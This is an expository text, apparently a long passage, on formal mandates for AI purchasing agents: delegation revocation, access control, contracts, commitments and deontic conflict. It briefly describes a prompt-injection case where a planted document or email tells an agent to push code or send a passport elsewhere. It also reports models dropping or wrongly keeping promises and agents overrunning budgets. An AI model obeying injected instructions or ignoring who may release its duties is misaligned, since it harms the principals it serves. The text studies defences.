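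If P and M both withdraw from B at the same time, B becomes unreachable and loses its authority. A program that checked each withdrawal separately against the original graph and then combined the results would let B keep its authority with no valid source, because neither withdrawal alone removes anyone. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs. On average, it left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in 21.25% of the sets.

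Suppose B needs both parents, perhaps because the company wants two agents with different instructions to agree before anyone orders bearings. SPKI could already express this in 1999. The director's certificate would name P and M together as a "threshold subject" and require two out of two. B would have authority only if P and M both signed certificates for it, and only for what both certificates allowed.

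If P withdraws, B must stop. The reachability formula wrongly returns the empty set because it checks only whether some route survives. It should check whether every required edge into B remains and comes from a party that still has authority. The programmer must also store the list of required parents separately from the graph. Otherwise, if the program deletes P→B and then checks whether all of B's remaining parents agree, it finds only M, which does agree, and B keeps an authority it should have lost.

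| Withdrawn | Who loses authority if one parent is enough | Who loses authority if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| P→B | Nobody | B |
| F→P | P | P and B |
| P→B and M→B together | B | B |

Liu and colleagues cover only the case where one parent is enough, and note that other policies need a different formula. They criticize the "tree cascade", the common method of revoking the recipient of a withdrawn delegation along with everyone downstream. The cascade revokes too much when one parent is enough, but their criticism doesn't apply when every agent needs all its parents, because the cascade then revokes exactly the right agents.

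Liu and colleagues used LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, for their main experiment. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several parents. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single edges under different methods.

| Method | Withdrawals handled exactly |
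|---|---|
| VERA's formula | 100% |
| Revoking the recipient and everyone downstream | 35.7% |
| Revoking downstream, but only within one organisation | 49.0% |

VERA was certain to score perfectly because its own formula supplies the correct answers, so only the other methods' results are informative. The tree cascade wrongly shut down a shared agent in all 320 withdrawals that the researchers selected because that agent had another parent. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have spread to another organisation, the method confined to one organisation left agents in the other with authority they should have lost.

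The 20 repetitions of each case were deterministic, so the evidence about how agents share work comes from 25 designed cases, not 500 independent ones. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from 28 applications published by other developers. In 31 of these graphs, a node had several parents, so sharing also occurs outside their own workflows. But 29 of the graphs contained cycles, which the formula does not cover until someone unrolls them into successive runs. In the other 18, the tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the edges, though neither the designed cases nor the published applications provide evidence from companies revoking real mandates.

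An outside supplier may also need to check a revocation without access to the company's systems. In VERA, whoever reports the revocation sends a list of the agents that lost authority and a surviving signed path for each agent that kept it. A dishonest reporter could make a working agent look cut off by leaving out one of its parents. To prevent this, the organisation that runs each agent signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the verifier checks the report against this list. All 260 attempts to omit a parent in the LangGraph experiment failed. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding which agents lost authority took about 2 milliseconds. Verifying the proof took just under half a second, nearly all of it spent on signatures.

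A correct list of who has lost authority doesn't stop work that is already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a worker that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and another worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase. If the director revokes a mandate on Tuesday morning, an order that the bearings agent queued on Monday night may still reach T on Tuesday afternoon.

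Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at the system that finally accepts the action, to block anything that depends on the retired authority. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority at its source. Two runs that also installed the barrier blocked it. The tests were small and used no real outside providers, but they show that the failure can happen and where a check must be placed to prevent it. If a provider can't confirm that it has closed off the old authority, their protocol reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success.

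They also handle workers with several sources of authority by listing the smallest sets of roots that would be sufficient. If either the finance director F or the operations manager O can authorise a worker, the list is {F}, {O}. If both must agree, it is {F, O}. When F withdraws, the second worker has to stop. The first can continue, but only after explicitly switching its work to O's authority, because otherwise a job that began under F's revoked mandate could finish as if O had authorised it.

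### Checking a chain against live permissions

A signed certificate records what was true when someone signed it. Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, instead keep the delegation graph in a live database and query it each time an agent tries to act. They build on relationship-based access control, in which a person's permissions follow from relationships such as owning a document or belonging to a team.

Their central rule says that an agent may access a resource if it meets two conditions. There must be an unbroken chain of valid delegations to it from a human who may access the resource. The agent must also have an active session in a scope that covers the resource, such as a department or a project. For a permission r, the set of parties who hold it becomes

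r = r_human ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents on a chain from someone in r_human)

A company can add agents without rewriting its existing rules for human permissions. If a buyer moves to another department and loses access to the parts catalogue, the agents that relied on the buyer's access lose it at the next check, and nobody has to find and revoke their mandates. With SPKI certificates, the agents would keep their access until the certificates expired or failed an online check.

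Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation:

- full, in which the agent can do everything the person can
- scoped, which covers only some actions or resources
- conditional, which holds only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network
- depth-bounded, which limits how many times agents can pass the authority on
- temporal, which expires
- group, which needs several principals to approve

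Depth bounds fill a gap in SPKI, where a subject can either delegate without limit or not at all. Group delegation corresponds to the diamond in which both parents are required, but the model supports it only weakly, because a trusted component checks the approvals before it adds the delegation to the graph. If an approver later withdraws approval, the delegation stays in the graph until somebody deletes it.

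They prove that whenever the system authorises an agent, some human has the permission, a valid chain leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in scope. The proof assumes that the company's existing rules meet six technical conditions, for example that agents and humans are separate types. The theorem rules out agents with no human behind them, but it does not establish attenuation, because the chain in the theorem does not depend on the action. In one example, a developer, Alice, can read documents and change code, and an agent in her chain is assigned to read documents. A malicious document contains an instruction to push code. The attack fails if the delegation has a condition restricting it to reading, but the theorem would still hold if someone forgot to add that condition.

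In tests on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the median live check took under 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 relationships in the database. Adding agents raised the median time by at most 32%, although the mean roughly doubled in the largest cases because a few checks were much slower.

Ibrahim and Li take their idea of delegation from contract law, where it means transferring a duty to someone else. But their formal model transfers only permissions, so, like the signed tuples, it cannot represent the operations manager's duty to reorder.

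### Whether an agent could ever obtain a right

All these checks concern the authority an agent has now. A cautious director might also want to know whether the bearings agent could obtain the right to order from U through any sequence of delegations that the rules allow. Access-control researchers call this the safety question, using "safety" in a much narrower sense than is usual in AI.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave the question its standard form. They describe a system as a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of simple operations: adding or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or an object. A rule that lets whoever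 controls a supplier account authorise an agent to order from it would look like this:

```
command allow_orders(manager, agent, account)
  if own in (manager, account)
  then enter order into (agent, account)
end
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a given right into a cell where it doesn't belong. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system of commands. Commands can make the matrix behave like the tape of a Turing machine, so that the right reaches such a cell exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that always answered the safety question would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The question is still undecidable without the commands that delete things, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University.

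The question becomes decidable if every command performs only one operation. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected a mistake in the original analysis of how hard this case is. Harrison and colleagues called single-operation systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, as would starting a sub-agent and giving it a right.

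The result concerns methods that must work for every system, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. In this system, now known as the take-grant model, a party with a "take" right over another can acquire the other's rights, and a party with a "grant" right over another can hand over its own. Parties can also create new nodes or give up rights. Because these rules are fixed, the safety question reduces to whether the graph contains certain kinds of path.

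The rules of delegation in a mandate system should be fixed and few. SPKI's reduction is a good example, because it intersects the permissions along a chain, and an intersection can never add anything. Unless the director signs something new, no chain that starts from the director's own mandate can give the bearings agent the right to order from U, however many agents the chain passes through. A chain that starts from the operations manager could, because her mandate names no supplier and an SPKI certificate cannot express the director's prohibition.

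## Mandates as contracts

A contract can express the operations manager's duty to reorder, which the signed tuple and the delegation graph cannot. In the formal literature, a contract records what one party must do for another. It can add five things to a permission, though few formal contracts include them all: a duty, a deadline, a test of success, a limit on the resources the work may use, and the consequences of a breach.

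Researchers write contracts as tuples too, so the notation does not show the difference. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a contract K = (S, E, M, I), whose fields cover the meaning of the task, the evidence the agent may use, the method it may follow and the authority behind it. From these fields the paper derives a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that satisfy all four and so need no further approval. The envelope is still a permission, because an agent that does nothing never leaves it. To express a duty, a contract has to count some inaction as failure.

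### Commitments

Munindar Singh's theory of commitments, from the 1990s, treats a duty as a promise between two parties. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) gives the usual form, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent): the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The reorder becomes

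C(purchasing agent, operations manager, stock below 100, order for 150 units placed)

The creditor field determines who can cancel the duty. Under the rule in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), only the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy allows can release a commitment. Seniority alone is not enough, so the finance director can't cancel the reorder by telling the agent not to bother, unless company policy gives the director that power.

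Language models don't follow this rule reliably. Wei and colleagues tested six in a scripted company chat, where the assistant promised a colleague to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. In most of the 1,080 test episodes, somebody then tried to cancel. With no policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise after 89% of direct cancellations by a colleague who had no power to release it. Some of that was forgetting, since the model also dropped 31% of the promises nobody had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from the same family, made the opposite mistake. It still carried out the promise in 69% of runs where the person it had promised cancelled directly, often a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation.

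A written policy didn't cure that second error, but four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled promises when they kept a ledger of their commitments. The model gpt-6-luna handled 49% of cases fully correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger. These results are a good reason to store a commitment's current state outside the conversation.

Plain commitments don't specify timing. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that the debtor can achieve the consequent even if the antecedent doesn't hold. An agent that ordered 150 units with 400 in stock would therefore have kept its promise. To fix this, the paper puts the timing rules inside the commitment, so that the debtor is liable for breaking them. It also calls a commitment safe only if the debtor has enough control to be sure of keeping it. The purchasing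 agent can promise to send an order within 24 hours, but it should not promise that the parts will arrive, because that depends on the supplier.

### Duties that begin with a breach

A deadline alone doesn't determine what the agent must do after missing it. Commercial contracts specify this in penalty clauses. Deontic logicians call the general pattern a contrary-to-duty obligation, a secondary duty that begins when someone breaks a primary one.

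Governatori and Milosevic, in *Dealing with contract violations* (2005), write such duties with the operator ⊗. The expression OA ⊗ OB means that A is obligatory and that, if A doesn't happen, B becomes obligatory as a repair. They use a contract for an application server as their example:

O(meet the quality standard) ⊗ O(replace within 3 days) ⊗ O(refund and pay $1,000)

A supplier that delivers a faulty service and replaces it on the second day owes nothing more under this chain. If three days pass without a replacement, it owes the refund and the penalty. A chain can end in a permission, such as a right to terminate, but one can't come earlier, because nobody can violate a permission, which leaves nothing to repair.

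The parts of a chain may appear in different clauses. Suppose one clause requires payment within seven days of an invoice, and another requires a customer who has missed that date to pay interest. Governatori and Milosevic's logic merges the two into one chain and discards any clause that the merged version already covers. It can also merge clauses whose duties fall on different parties. This is useful for an agent with several managers, since one manager may have written the duty and another the consequence of neglecting it.

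A secondary duty differs from a free choice, although some contract languages treat them alike. *Who's to Blame?*, a blog post on Hvitved's survey of these languages, compares treating the duty as a choice to the attitude of a driver who can afford the tickets and so regards speeding as an option. If the operations manager writes "order the parts or tell me you haven't", an AI agent that treats this as a free choice and looks for the easiest way to comply will send the message every time.

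To monitor a contract, Governatori and Milosevic translate the logic into a language that a program uses to track events. If the required event hasn't happened by the deadline, the program generates a violation event, which activates the fallback duty. The program therefore records an agent's inaction, which leaves no trace in Racioppi's proxy.

The logic also has an axiom that anything obligatory is permitted. The drafters of a single contract can make sure this is true, but nothing guarantees it when three managers write their mandates separately.

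### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, are more concerned with agents that don't stop. They cite a research system in which two agents went round in a loop of clarifying questions for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven fields, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). Here is how the reorder would fit:

| Symbol | Meaning | The reorder |
|---|---|---|
| I | Format of the input and rules for checking it | Part number and stock level |
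| O | Format and minimum quality of the output | An order in the company's standard form |
| S | Skills the agent may use, including tools | The ordering tool |
| R | A budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls or money | €7,500 |
| T | Start time and permitted duration τ | 24 hours from the start |
| Φ | Weighted success criteria | 150 units; €50 each |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract regardless of success | Budget used up, time over, cancellation or fatal error |

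The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a threshold θ:

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

The term 1[φᵢ] is 1 if the agent meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. If quantity has a weight of 0.6, price has a weight of 0.4 and θ is 0.6, an order for 150 units at €70 each counts as a success because it meets the quantity criterion, even though it misses the price criterion. A manager who requires both must set θ above 0.6.

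A contract starts as a draft. It becomes active once someone activates it and the resources are available, and it should then end in exactly one of four states:

- fulfilled, if the success score reaches θ
- violated, if the consumption of some resource reaches its budget, cᵢ ≥ bᵢ
- expired, if the time since the start exceeds τ
- terminated, if someone cancels it

The published conditions for "fulfilled" and "violated" overlap. An order for exactly €7,500 under a budget of €7,500 meets both, although Ye and Tan elsewhere treat consumption up to and including the budget as compliant. Replacing ≥ with > would fix that case, but both conditions would still hold if delivery brought the cost to €7,800, so an implementation also has to check the budget before it declares success. Ye and Tan clearly intend this, since they describe a fulfilled contract as one that succeeded within its limits.

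All four states are final, which is a more serious problem for the reorder. If the agent places no order within 24 hours, the contract expires and the agent owes nothing, even though stock is still low. Stopping is the right response to a runaway loop, but it also frees a negligent agent from its obligation. The contract also has no field for the creditor or the trigger, so another program would have to notice that stock had fallen and activate the contract.

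For delegation, Ye and Tan require the total consumption of all agents to stay within the parent's budget, the same condition that applies to a delegation graph. They add a reserve, typically 10–15%, and return unspent money to a common pool when an agent finishes. This can make room for the bearings order that failed earlier under a fixed split. With a 10% reserve, the purchasing agent keeps €2,000 of its €20,000 and gives the bearings and motors agents €9,000 each. The motors agent finishes after spending €5,000, and its unspent €4,000 raises the pool to €6,000. The bearings agent needs €12,000 for its two orders and can take the missing €3,000 from the pool. If the motors agent were still working, the pool would hold only €2,000 and the second bearings order would have to wait.

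The system gets a model call's token count only when the call ends, so a contract can block the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the token limit.

Ye and Tan tested the framework in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now several generations old. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. The agents worked on each problem twice, once with a contract that limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once without one, with no token limit and at most six rounds.

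| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token budget can't explain much of the 90% saving. The average run under contract used about 7% of its 50,000 tokens, so few runs can have reached the cap. The agents with a contract also received prompts about their remaining budget and had half as many rounds, and those differences are more likely causes. They solved 37 problems, against 42 for the agents without a contract. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 70 problems the experiment can't rule out a real loss.

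In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics under a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of budget conservation, but this result was nearly certain because the system checked that the agents' shares added up to no more than the total before handing them out. One agent with a share of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the system halted it, an overrun that the gap in enforcement allows.

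The third experiment varied the reasoning effort and time allowed for 50 logic puzzles. Agents solved 70% with no extended reasoning and an 8-second limit, and 86% with medium reasoning and 30 seconds. In the middle setting, runs averaged 12.5 seconds against a 10-second limit, so some must have exceeded it. In the last experiment, on 24 crisis messages, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted it. The experiments are decent evidence that limits and budget-aware prompts prevent expensive runs, but they don't test whether a contract makes an agent perform a duty it would otherwise neglect.

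### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent breaches, including those in the middle of a call. The agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sandbox from which it can act only through the contract's tools. With each call, the agent submits a mathematical proof that the call respects the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent can correct the proof or try something else.

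This contract is a tuple as well, K = (Σ, C, View, 𝒯, ctrl, stop). Σ is the set of possible states of the contract's records, and C(s) means that state s satisfies the clauses. View determines how much of the state the agent sees, 𝒯 is its list of tools, ctrl is a control routine that the Airlock runs by itself, and stop tests whether the contract is inactive. Each tool also has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i from state s might pass through or end in state s′. If the agent sees the view v, it has to prove this:

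For every active state s where View(s) = v and C(s) holds, at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

The agent may not see everything relevant, such as an order still in progress, so it must cover every state that looks the same to it as the actual one. There must also be at least one outcome, because if the model listed none for a call, the claim that all its outcomes are acceptable would be trivially true.

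The €7,900 order passes a check on its arguments, although S may add up to €300 for delivery. Here the model of the ordering tool includes the delivery charge, so the order might cost €8,200. That is over the finance director's limit, so no proof exists that the order is acceptable. For a €7,700 order, the proof is one line of arithmetic. The records may change while the agent prepares a proof, so the agent can also prove that the call will remain acceptable after a stated number of steps by the control routine.

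The director doesn't have to turn a total budget into separate rules for each payment. The agent can divide the money in any way, provided it proves each time that it will stay within the total. Racioppi's proxy must be able to decide every rule by itself, whereas the Airlock only checks a proof that the agent has to find. The Airlock's clauses can therefore be much more complex.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the idea with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The clauses cap spending at €2,000, allow the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and require hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10 by a fixed model and prompt. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address planted in an email. Both attempts fail because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, so the Airlock doesn't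 need to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

A standard contract can end in three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting don't hold. It is settled if the agent proves it has reached the goal, and the Airlock then pays the agreed fee without further approval from the client. It is terminated if the control routine detects a reason to end it, such as an approaching deadline, and the client then gets a refund.

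The guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A1 | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements |
| A2 | Each tool's model includes everything the tool can actually do |
| A3 | The control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant |
| A4 | The Airlock runs as specified |
| A5 | The records remain a correct description of the world |
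| A6 | If the records satisfy the clauses, the parties have the protection they specified |
| A7 | The agent can act only through the Airlock |

Under A1 to A4, the records satisfy the clauses at every instant from the start of the contract to its close (Theorem 1), and a standard contract ends in at most one of the three ways, and only under the agreed conditions (Theorem 2). Adding A5 and A6 extends the protection from the records to the world (Theorem 3). With A7 as well, all this holds for every agent, including a malicious one, and a standard contract with a deadline begins settlement or termination by that deadline (Theorem 5).

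The main attraction is that none of the assumptions requires the agent to be competent or honest, but they do require a lot of everyone else. If S adds €500 for delivery when the model allows for at most €300, A2 is false, and an order with a valid proof can break the director's limit. Ciliberto and colleagues have written their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. This is strong evidence that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions hold for a particular supplier.

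A proof also cannot repair a badly written contract. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet evaluated the method in practice, so nobody knows how often agents would find the proofs in time or how much computation the search would take. The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves subcontracts to later work.

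The guarantees also don't cover whether the work gets done. An agent that never makes a call doesn't break any clause, and the contract ends at the deadline with a refund. This is still better for the operations manager than Ye and Tan's expiry, because the parties decide in advance what happens when the contract ends. The control routine runs without the agent's cooperation, so it could also carry out a fallback.

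### The reorder as a contract

Before writing the contract, the operations manager has to decide what counts as an acceptable result. *MANDATE* (2026), a specification whose software is still in progress, borrows the idea of tolerances from systems engineering and defines acceptable success by a minimum, a target and a set of constraints, which apply to every plan the agent might follow. The manager could set a minimum of 100 units, a target of 150 and a maximum price of €50. An order for 120 units within that price would then be acceptable. If she left out the minimum, the framework would report the gap instead of producing a finished specification.

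Her actual mandate has no such tolerance. It also has no fallback, so assume that she adds one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The purchasing agent |
| Creditor | The operations manager |
| Trigger | Stock of the part falls from 100 or more to below 100 |
| Duty | Send an order for 150 units at €50 each |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the trigger |
| Success | The ordering system shows that the order went out with that quantity and price |
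| Budget | €7,500 |
| Fallback | Within one hour of missing the deadline, tell the manager and explain why |
| Release | By the manager or someone she names |

In Governatori and Milosevic's notation, the core of it is:

stock falls below 100 ⊢ O(order 150 units within 24 hours) ⊗ O(tell the manager within the next hour)

If stock drops from 104 to 96 at 10:00 on Tuesday, the agent has until 10:00 on Wednesday to order. If it doesn't, the monitor records a breach and the agent must tell the manager by 11:00. An order at 10:30 doesn't remove the duty to tell her. In this logic, A ⊗ B ⊗ A reduces to A ⊗ B, because an agent can't repair a breach by doing late what it failed to do on time. If the manager still wants the parts on Wednesday afternoon, she has to add a late order as a separate duty with its own deadline.

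The trigger is worded "stock falls below 100" because that happens once, whereas stock stays below 100 until the delivery arrives, which may take weeks. If the trigger were "stock is below 100", a monitor that checked every hour would create a new duty to buy 150 units each time. The monitor should also be separate from the agent and alert the manager itself if the agent misses the fallback, since a crashed agent will miss both deadlines.

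### Combining the three forms

The contract requires the purchasing agent to place the order but doesn't authorize it to do so in a system that denies by default. The operations manager also has to sign a grant in the tuple form, like g₂, for the proxy to match the call against. If the purchasing agent passes the work to another agent, a delegation graph has to show that the second agent's authority traces back to the manager.

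Delegating a duty works differently from delegating a permission. Under the release rule for commitments, the purchasing agent still owes the order to the manager after delegating the job, because only the creditor's side can release the agent. If two sub-agents share the reorder, their budgets must add up to at most €7,500, but the quantities they must order have to add up to at least 150 units. A check that allowed only reductions would accept duties of 50 units each and leave the factory 50 units short.

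*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines contracts with a graph. Each delegation from one agent to another creates a commitment record containing the requested outcome and its terms, the current stage, and what each party must do at that stage. Links between the records show which commitments support which others. If a sub-agent fails to order its share, the purchasing agent can follow the link to its own promise to the operations manager. No agent needs a plan of the whole system.

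| | Signed tuple | Delegation graph | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it expresses | Which calls the agent may make, and within what limits | Who gave authority to whom, and who loses it after a withdrawal | Duties, deadlines, success criteria, budgets and fallback duties, though few versions have them all |
| What it omits | Duties, and the mandates of other principals | Duties, and in SPKI also prohibitions | Usually the source of the agent's authority |
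| Cost of checking | A few quick comparisons per call | One step per link, or one quick database query per call | Continuous monitoring for duties; with proofs, a search by the agent that may be long or fail |
| Job in a combined system | Allow, hold or refuse each call | Trace the authority behind the call to a principal | Notice when a required call is missing and start the fallback |

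## What counts as a conflict between mandates

A mandate conflict is a possible situation in which no available course of action satisfies all the mandates in force. It counts as a conflict even if it hasn't happened yet. The purchasing agent could work under the finance director's limits and the operations manager's reorder rule for months without trouble, because on most days it can obey both.

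### Duties, permissions and prohibitions in symbols

Deontic logic writes O p for "p is obligatory", P p for "p is permitted" and F p for "p is forbidden", where p is a statement such as "the agent orders the part from S". Logicians usually start from O and define the other two:

F p = O¬p
P p = ¬O¬p

Forbidding an order therefore means requiring that it not happen, and an order is permitted if there is no such requirement.

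*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) illustrates the basic clashes with everyday rules. A duty to pay in cash clashes with a duty to pay by card (O p and O q), but only if both concern the same payment, since a tenant can pay the rent in cash and taxes by card. A duty can also clash with a prohibition on the same action (O p and O¬p), as when one rule requires people to leave a building because of a fire and another forbids it because of a sandstorm outside. A permission can also clash with a prohibition (P p and O¬p).

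When one rule permits an action and another prohibits it, only taking the action breaks a rule. Someone who is both permitted and forbidden to leave a building breaks neither rule by staying, because a permission to leave doesn't require leaving. An AI agent can therefore satisfy both mandates by not acting, but the principal who gave the permission then gets no benefit from it and may not know why.

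### Why standard deontic logic can't hold a conflict

Normative conflicts seem common, but standard deontic logic makes them logically impossible, as Lou Goble observes in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009). This is because of axiom D, O p → ¬O¬p, which means that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. In *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017) give the familiar example of a soldier who has orders to kill and a moral duty not to. Under axiom D this is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

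Dropping D doesn't solve the problem, because two other plausible principles remain. Agglomeration combines duties: if p is obligatory and q is obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. Inheritance passes a duty on to whatever it entails: if p can't happen without q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too. Suppose p and q can't both happen, and let r be anything at all:

1. O p (the first duty)
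2. O q (the second duty)
3. O(p ∧ q), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration
4. Necessarily, if p ∧ q then r, because p ∧ q can never happen
5. O r, from 3 and 4 by inheritance

Since r could be "the agent sends €50,000 to a stranger", an agent that reasoned this way would have a duty to do everything as soon as two managers disagreed. Logicians call this deontic explosion. Another common principle, that "ought" implies "can", brings back the contradiction even without D. The forum post *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* gives the argument: if Alice ought to do A and ought not to do A, then by agglomeration she ought to both do A and not do A, so she can do both, which is impossible.

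One solution is to weaken the principles. Goble developed a group of logics that restrict inheritance. According to *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012), these logics come close to the power of the standard logic only if the user adds certain statements by hand. The paper proposes logics that don't require this.

A weaker logic may lose inferences people rely on. If the agent must order from S or U, and must not order from S, people would conclude that it must order from U. A usable logic should keep that inference, accept conflicts and avoid explosion. Robaldo and Pozzato report that, of the twelve logics with revised axioms in a later survey by Goble, only one and a slight variant of it do all three.

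### Conflicting norms, consistent duties

Another remedy allows norms to conflict without changing the logic of duties. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, distinguish a norm, which is a rule with conditions, from the duty or permission it produces when it applies. The duties and permissions that a reasoner derives may not conflict, even when the norms do.

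Suppose the operations manager had named S in her reorder rule. The agent's store of mandates would then contain these two norms:

stock falls below 100 ⇒ O(order from S)
S has not been audited ⇒ O¬(order from S)

Storing both creates no inconsistency. If stock falls before the audit, both apply, and the reasoner has to find out which is stronger before it derives anything. If it can't, Governatori and Rotolo's cautious approach derives neither the duty nor the prohibition. Explosion can't occur because O p and O¬p never appear together.

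Suspending the two conclusions could backfire in an agent that treats everything not forbidden as permitted. With the prohibition suspended, that agent would be free to order from S. An implementation therefore also has to hold the disputed action until somebody settles the conflict.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) also keeps norms separate from what the agent should do. The paper's simulated cleaning robot has norms such as keeping the rooms clean and not letting people get hurt. When it can't obey them all, it temporarily suspends some, with a penalty that depends on their importance, and obeys the rest.

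A robot can cope with a conflict without reporting it. Robaldo and Pozzato similarly criticize the logics in Goble's survey because nearly all of them represent a conflict as just another consistent formula. Their system links conflicting statements with an explicit "is in conflict with" relation, so that lawmakers can find the conflict and change the law. The managers of a purchasing agent also need to know when their rules conflict. If the agent obeys the compliance officer without reporting the conflict, the operations manager may not learn that her rule has been suspended until the parts run out.

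### A limit on a grant is not a prohibition

"At most €8,000 an order" can mean two things. The finance director may mean "I authorise no more than this", which limits the director's own grant and leaves another principal free to authorise more. Or the director may mean "nobody may exceed this", which is a prohibition that binds the agent even if someone else wants a larger order.

Governatori and Rotolo's distinction between weak and strong permission makes the difference precise. An action is weakly permitted if it isn't forbidden, and strongly permitted if some norm explicitly permits it. An agent that denies by default needs a strong permission. If the director only grants authority to spend up to €8,000, a €9,000 order is still weakly permitted, and the operations manager can supply the strong permission. If the director prohibits orders above €8,000, the €9,000 order isn't weakly permitted.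 In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, a strong permission implies a weak one, so the manager's permission and the director's prohibition can't both hold.

Suppose that in early March, before the compliance officer's ban, the operations manager requires the orders below and signs a grant for each. Suppose also that the company has given her the power to do so.

| Order she requires | If the limits apply only to the director's grant | If the limits bind everyone |
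|---|---|---|
| €9,000 of bearings from T | The agent orders on her authority | Conflict over the €8,000 cap |
| €3,000 of bearings from U | The agent orders on her authority | Conflict over the list of suppliers |
| The €7,500 reorder, after €15,000 of orders on the director's authority that month | The agent orders, and the director's total stays at €15,000 | Conflict, because the total would reach €22,500 |

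The director wrote "all" and "only", so the limits apply to everyone. If the director had written "the agent may order parts for me from S or T, up to €8,000 an order", the limits would have applied only to the director's grant.

This difference is easy to lose when a mandate is translated into formal notation. In Racioppi's tuple, the constraint "total ≤ €8,000" limits only the grant it sits in, and the published decision function can't apply one manager's prohibition to calls made under another's mandate. If the wording of a spending cap is unclear, it is safer to treat the cap as a prohibition until the director can be asked. One question to the director can clear up a false conflict, but mistaking a prohibition for a limit on a single grant can cost the company money that the director meant to protect.

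A missing grant is not a conflict either. If the operations manager had signed only the duty to reorder, nobody would have objected to the order, and she could add the grant herself.

### What brings a conflict about

Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management*, divide conflicts by the information needed to detect them. Modality conflicts can be detected from the rules alone, because one rule requires or permits what another forbids for the same agent, action and target. Application-specific conflicts depend on something outside the rules, such as a limited resource or a general principle of the organisation. The purchasing example has few modality conflicts and many application-specific ones.

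**Direct contradiction.** If the operations manager had named S as her supplier, her duty would contradict the compliance officer's ban. A program could detect this by comparing the two texts, without any information about the parts or the market.

**Timing.** In the first half of March the agent may still buy from S, but only from Monday to Friday, and it must order within 24 hours of stock falling below 100. If this happens on a Friday evening, the agent can order before midnight, and if it happens on a Sunday, the agent can order early on Monday. But if it happens on a Saturday, the deadline passes on Sunday and the agent has to break one of the two mandates. A deadline of three days would remove the conflict.

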